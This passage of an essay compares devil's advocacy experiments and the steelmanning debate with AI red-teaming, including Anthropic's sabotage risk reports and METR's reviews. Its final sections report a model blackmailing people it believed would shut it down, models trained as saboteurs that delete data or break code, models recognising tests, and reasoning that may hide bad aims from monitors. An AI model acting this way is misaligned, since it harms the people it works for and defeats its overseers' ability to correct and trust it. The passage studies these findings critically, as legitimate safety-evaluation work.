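Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, tried all three methods on a case problem, with groups meeting either in person or through computers. The groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than the groups using either of the other methods. Groups working through computers also considered more solutions than those meeting in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Their members were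 happier with the process but no more satisfied with the decision.

Outperforming an unopposed expert is fairly easy, because a group that hears only a recommendation has less to work with than one that also hears a critique. It is harder to outperform a group that talks the problem through to a consensus. Earlier experiments had found that both conflict methods led to better strategic decisions than consensus did, and Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) investigated why in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did alone. The consensus groups made less use of their members' abilities.

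Members may not enjoy working with an appointed devil's advocate. When Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three group methods in 1986, people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. Two later experiments copied that design but had the groups run a company in a management game. Members were most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, which also left their companies in the best long-term position. However, those experiments had only 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers across four conditions. An even split would put four student groups and two manager groups in each condition, which is too few to overturn earlier results.

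Devil's advocacy may also suit some groups better than others. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task using either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. They first sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions and connections a person makes when thinking about a problem. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. In groups of less complex thinkers, it led to worse recommendations and less equal participation than in the other groups. Perhaps this is because a devil's advocate only criticizes a plan, leaving the group to work out a replacement, whereas dialectical inquiry supplies one.

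Fjermestad concludes that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because when a company adopts a method and does well, we can't know how it would have done without it. But most of the groups in the experiments were students, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments lacked leadership, which clearly played a part in the field studies. A student who criticises a classmate's plan doesn't risk a promotion, so appointed critics may be bolder in the laboratory than in front of their boss.

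### The same words from a believer

Nemeth asked whether an appointed critic helps a group as much as authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who believes the dissenting view. In her first experiment, begun in 1998, she and her students seated four people at a table divided by partitions and let them communicate only by computer. The four had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands, the lowest "$1 to $75,000" and the highest over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which they knew people would favour a low figure, and everybody started below $150,000.

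The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted. In one condition, all the others agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion. In the third, this person made the same arguments, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and recorded which side each thought favoured.

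The people who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position. Nemeth writes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along.

The comparison she gives doesn't support a claim this strong. People who heard the devil's advocate defended their own view more than people who heard the sincere dissenter did, but the exercise backfired only if they also defended it more than people who heard no opposition.

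Participants in the first experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, so they may have discounted someone who might not mean it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this possibility in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections in every condition. She was a sincere dissenter in one condition and a devil's advocate in the other three, where participants either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she agreed with it. The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

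People who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than anyone else. It made no difference whether participants knew the devil's advocate's own opinion, or what that opinion was.

One devil's advocate agreed with the arguments she was asked to make. She used the same words as the sincere dissenter, and listeners had been told that both believed what they said. The only difference was that an experimenter had asked her to play the part. Yudkowsky's argument about soldiers who fight equally well on any side can't easily explain why this mattered, because it is about how much a listener can infer from what an arguer says, and here the arguments and the stated opinion were the same. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't hope to change her mind, and because playing a part doesn't show the courage of real dissent.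 Her experiments didn't test these explanations separately.

They also didn't measure whether a group decided well, because there is no correct price for pain and suffering, and a long list of solutions isn't a decision. Because the objections were scripted, the critic couldn't follow up on a weak answer, which is much of what a good devil's advocate does in a real meeting.

### Better than nobody, worse than a believer

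Nemeth's results don't contradict the management experiments, because an appointed critic can easily be better than no critic and worse than one who believes what they argue. The management experiments mostly compared an appointed critic with no critic and scored the group's plan. Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a critic who believed the argument, and scored the ideas individuals came up with.

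Even the defensive thinking that Nemeth found need not make a decision worse. Members who defend a plan may stay just as attached to it and still fix the faults a critic has found. Groups in the management experiments had a reason to do this because they had to produce a recommendation after hearing the criticism. Nemeth's measures would not detect that kind of improvement.

Real disagreement can improve decisions too. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a problem in which members had to pool their information to find the best option. For example, three people might be choosing between two job applicants, Ann and Ben. All three know the same three good points about Ann. Each also knows two good points about Ben that the others don't, which makes six in all. Each person therefore prefers Ann, although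 together they know twice as many good things about Ben. When members agree from the start, they have little reason to share what they know.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the start made better decisions, even when nobody's first choice was the right one. A dissenter can therefore help a group even when wrong, as Nemeth also thinks. Callard wants devil's advocates to bring out information that group members have not shared, but the dissenters in this experiment believed what they said.

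### When nobody disagrees

Yudkowsky's advice to find someone who really believes a view therefore has some experimental support, though he gave it for a different reason, that he couldn't argue well for something he didn't believe. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that a manager who finds a believer would do better to let her speak for herself, because appointing her as the official devil's advocate may remove the benefit.

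Mill gave much the same advice in *On Liberty* (1859), saying that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. In a passage that Terzian and Corbalán also quote, he treats a skilful devil's advocate only as a substitute when no believer is available, and the experiments suggest roughly the same thing.

Groups often need a devil's advocate because someone who sincerely disagrees may be absent or may give in. Nemeth says that in real juries, the final verdict matches the majority on the first ballot almost 90 per cent of the time. She takes this as a sign of the majority's power, though the evidence could also persuade most jurors at once and the rest later.

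In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview by Schlitz, Nemeth described how the investment firm Finchwood Capital challenges its own decisions. After researching and choosing a stock, its staff spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, and then have to answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without an actual dissenter.

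One firm's routine is weak evidence, especially with no similar firm for comparison. But several days of work should turn up objections that a ten-minute exercise would miss. The writers will probably also persuade themselves a little, as the debaters did, which could be useful when they are about to spend money on the opposite conclusion.

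## How do steelmanning and AI red-teaming differ from devil's advocacy?

Steelmanning means constructing and answering the strongest version of a view you do not hold. Red-teaming means assigning people or programs to find failures in a system, plan or safety argument. As in devil's advocacy, people can do either without believing the case they are making. The main difference is how people can judge the work. A devil's advocate succeeds if the group decides better, which is hard to see in a single meeting, whereas a red-teamer who finds a fault in a computer system can usually demonstrate it.

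### The drains and the street

The word "steelmanning" plays on "strawmanning", which means answering a weaker argument than the one your opponent made. The usual alternative to steelmanning is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. You pass if you can state your opponents' view so well that they take you for a believer.

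Suppose your neighbour opposes a new block of flats because it would spoil the look of the street she has lived on for thirty years. You favour the flats, but you try to steelman her position. The best argument you can think of is that the drains already flood in heavy rain and couldn't cope with forty more households. This may well be a better argument than hers, and the council should hear it. But your neighbour has never thought about the drains, and replacing them wouldn't change her mind. To pass the Ideological Turing Test, you would have to explain her objection about the street in a way she recognised.

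You don't have to agree with your neighbour to do either. The drains argument is good if it gives the council a strong reason to refuse, but you are the only judge of that unless you show it to someone else. She judges the other version, so your being pleased with it isn't enough to pass.

### Yudkowsky's later objections

Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, reposts two of Yudkowsky's remarks on steelmanning. In the earlier one, a 2016 comment on Ozy Brennan's essay *Against Steelmanning*, Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication", and that the Ideological Turing Test is the right tool for that. He saw a use for steelmanning when you have met only a garbled version of an idea, such as Deepak Chopra's account of quantum mechanics, and want to guess what a smart believer might think. He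 also accepted offering a steelman to reveal your own assumptions. He added that if you accept someone's conclusion for a different reason, you can say so and move on, provided they don't need their original argument later.

In the second, blunter remark, from a private Facebook thread in 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, were both on record as saying that people should stop steelmanning each other. Karnofsky had complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resembled his actual views. Yudkowsky added that a steelman is usually weaker than the real argument, and that if the other person has no good argument, it is false to pretend they do. He said anyone who wants to look for better arguments "because they might exist" should leave the other person out of it. He made the same point in a 2023 interview with the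 podcaster Lex Fridman, saying he wanted people to understand him, not to interpret him charitably.

These remarks are mostly about misrepresenting other people, while the 2008 post was about deceiving yourself, but the advice is similar. In 2008 Yudkowsky told readers to find someone who really believes the view, and in the Ideological Turing Test such believers judge how well you present it. His exception for private searching is close to the curiosity he recommended in 2008.

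### Whether repairing arguments is normal

Bensinger calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill". He argues that what another person believes is a question of fact, and that steelmanning can turn it into a game of awarding points fairly to both sides. If you replace someone's mistaken belief with a better one, you make the mistake harder to notice and the person's behaviour harder to understand. He would rather people concentrate on the subject itself, try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests, and look for cruxes, the points that would change somebody's mind. He reserves steelmanning for brainstorming, where it can help people come up with new ideas.

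Zack Davis thinks this is backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), he points out that the Ideological Turing Test measures how well you understand someone else's view of the world, when you usually want to understand the world itself. He says he couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and that this is basically fine, because he already has strong reasons to doubt it and his time is limited. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test on his views before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes.

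Repairing arguments, on the other hand, seems to Davis like something any truth-seeker would do unprompted. You learn nothing if you only rebut the flaw in a criticism of your idea, but fixing the criticism first may expose a real weakness in the idea. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggested change after improving it. He concedes that some people who think they are steelmanning are making the argument worse, and says the cure is to ask them to restate the original.

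Davis's and Bensinger's essays are closer than their titles suggest, because Bensinger also puts learning about the subject first. A commenter on Davis's essay suggested using steelmanning to assess positions and the Ideological Turing Test to understand people. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* also treats them as tools for different jobs. This seems right. A council deciding about the flats should consider the drains even if no objector has mentioned them, but somebody seeking a compromise with the neighbour needs to know that the neighbour is worried about the street. Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest when people steelman a position while claiming to understand the person who holds it.

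Whether Yudkowsky's 2008 worry about avoided objections applies to a steelman depends on why someone builds it. Someone who steelmans a view because she really wonders whether it is true has a reason to seek out the objections that make her nervous. But she still chooses and judges the argument herself, so she may settle on a version that looks impressive but that she already knows how to answer, and end up more confident than before with less reason to be.

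Someone steelmanning a view can show her version to a person who holds that view, or read the view's best defender, which is often quicker than inventing a defence. Ruse complained that Dawkins had ignored Plantinga, whose strong version of the opposing case was already in print. Building the case yourself is most useful when nobody competent has done it.

### Failures in a model

Testers who look for failures in an AI model don't have to believe there are any. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), a trial safety report on Claude Opus 4, drew on an audit that put the model in hundreds of invented situations. In some extreme ones, the model tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anyone with access to the model can run the same situation again and count how often this happens. The tester's sincerity therefore makes no difference, just as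 a speaker's sincerity makes no difference when listeners can check the argument for themselves.

People can still disagree about what a failure means. Anthropic argued that the blackmail was rare, that the model didn't try to hide it, and that the behavior didn't reflect how the model acts in ordinary use. Readers can question Anthropic's motives and choice of evidence here, as they would with anyone making an argument.

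Finding nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose a tester has probability *d* of finding a serious fault if there is one, and never reports a fault that isn't there. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is:

P(nothing found | fault) / P(nothing found | no fault) = 1 − *d*

Someone who starts at 50 per cent that the model has a serious fault should drop to about 9 per cent if *d* is 0.9, but only to about 47 per cent if *d* is 0.1. We therefore learn almost nothing when a lazy or nervous tester finds no fault. Yudkowsky's worry about avoided objections applies again, since a tester who would rather not delay a colleague's launch may never try the situations most likely to cause trouble.

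Even a diligent search can miss rare faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built 297 scenarios in which models worked as researchers inside an AI company, and used automated graders and human reviewers to look for sabotage. If a model misbehaved at random in one scenario out of a hundred, a single pass through all 297 would miss the misbehaviour about 5 per cent of the time. At a rate of one in a thousand, that rises to about 74 per cent.

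Unlike a business plan, a model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic reported clear written signs of such recognition in about 5 per cent of one set of test conversations with Opus 4, and saw little change in its behaviour in those cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without writing anything about it. METR also advised Anthropic to work harder to collect and document incidents, so that a claim to have found nothing worrying would be more convincing.

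### Planting a flaw to test the searchers

One way to estimate *d* is to plant a fault and see whether the searchers find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this with five versions of a Claude model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two as harmless comparisons. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, using the settings of a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who does the human part of Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

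He judged all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the two harmless models. The harmless models mattered because an auditor who accused every model would also have caught all three saboteurs.

The automated auditor did much worse by itself, exposing only one of the three. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the averages and the overall summary obscured them. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, so the sabotage didn't stand out. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the models had been compared with an ordinary released model.

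Three saboteurs are too few for a precise estimate. An auditor who catches such models only half the time would still catch all three in one experiment out of eight. Unlike an auditor of a real model, Bowman also knew he was looking for saboteurs. The researchers hadn't trained the models to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about a model that conceals its aims or behaves well when it recognises a test.

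METR had raised much the same objection to two earlier exercises, which Anthropic cited in the pilot report as evidence that its audits work. METR was not surprised that auditors caught behaviour so common and easy to trigger, and thought this showed little about whether they would catch something subtle. When flaws are planted, a searcher's sincerity doesn't matter because everyone can see the score, but the score applies only to flaws like the ones planted.

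### Attacking the case for safety

Red-teaming comes closest to devil's advocacy when reviewers attack a written argument that a model is safe. The pilot report argued that Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotaging people's work in a way that later contributed to a catastrophe. It relied on the general claims that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. It then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research.

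Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both challenged the safety case in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and both saw evidence that the public didn't. They accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but criticised parts of the case for it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalls that the internal team checked the facts and disagreed with some of the framing.

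METR mainly disputed the claim about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs can check it for signs of bad intentions. METR argued that a model might pursue a bad aim out of something like habit, without writing the aim down. This would be more likely if training had penalised the model for writing such things, because it could learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour.

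METR therefore asked how much pressure of this kind Anthropic had applied. Anthropic first replied that the amount was negligible, then investigated further and found that it might not have been. The pilot report attributes this to internal miscommunications that came to light only because of METR's questions. Anthropic revised parts of the report and says the work with METR sped up changes in how it trains newer models. A devil's advocate could have got the same result with the same question, provided they knew enough to ask it and had the standing to insist on an answer.

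An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how many Anthropic fixed. METR still thought Anthropic had been too confident that its tests would work on a model that recognised them, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

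Unlike a devil's advocate, these reviewers give their own verdict. A devil's advocate has to object to any plan, but METR was free to accept or reject Anthropic's conclusion. Its agreement is therefore some evidence for that conclusion, and how much depends on how readily METR would have disagreed.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

METR came closer to disagreeing in 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 could have put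 the chance at 40 per cent, and the survey would still have looked unanimous.

Five of them chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it warned that the follow-up could bias the results. If a company double-checks only the answers it finds alarming, its errors will tend to make the results more reassuring. Yudkowsky's clever arguer selects evidence in a similar way, though he does it on purpose.

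METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer who steelmanned Anthropic's case by silently replacing it with a better one would have reached the same conclusion, but nobody would have learned that the survey was weak. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer.

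The most recent reviews concern Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than a complaint about a survey, because such a threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

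### Who the critics are and what they can stop

The internal reviewers work for the company whose product they criticise. Like a devil's advocate who shares the group's hopes, they may miss the same problems as the authors, though they also know better where to look. METR is a separate organisation, and Bowman says it has no financial relationship with Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that bind accountants. These ties don't make METR's specific findings wrong, since anyone can see that "below 50 per cent" is a wide range, but they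 matter more when METR vouches for evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic could also limit what METR published. It could veto the reviews of the February report and the October review, though METR says Anthropic didn't redact anything from them. For the November review, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication, but METR says it did not design that pilot to provide robust accountability.

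Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Even an independent reviewer can therefore point out gaps in the reasoning but has trouble showing that the conclusion is false.

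None of these reviews could have stopped a release, because they came after the models were public, whereas the Church's devil's advocate spoke before the canonization. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and the pilot report and its reviews followed in October. The report didn't count towards any decision under Anthropic's safety policy, because the model hadn't reached the capability level that would have required such a report. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, the public had been using the model for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low without those weeks of use, so part of its evidence for safety was only available after the release.

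Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, which could let them raise problems earlier. Gyges objects that Anthropic could still withdraw whatever authority it gave them. In the planted-flaw experiment, even Bowman, an Anthropic employee who was nearly certain of what he had found, wrote only that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs.
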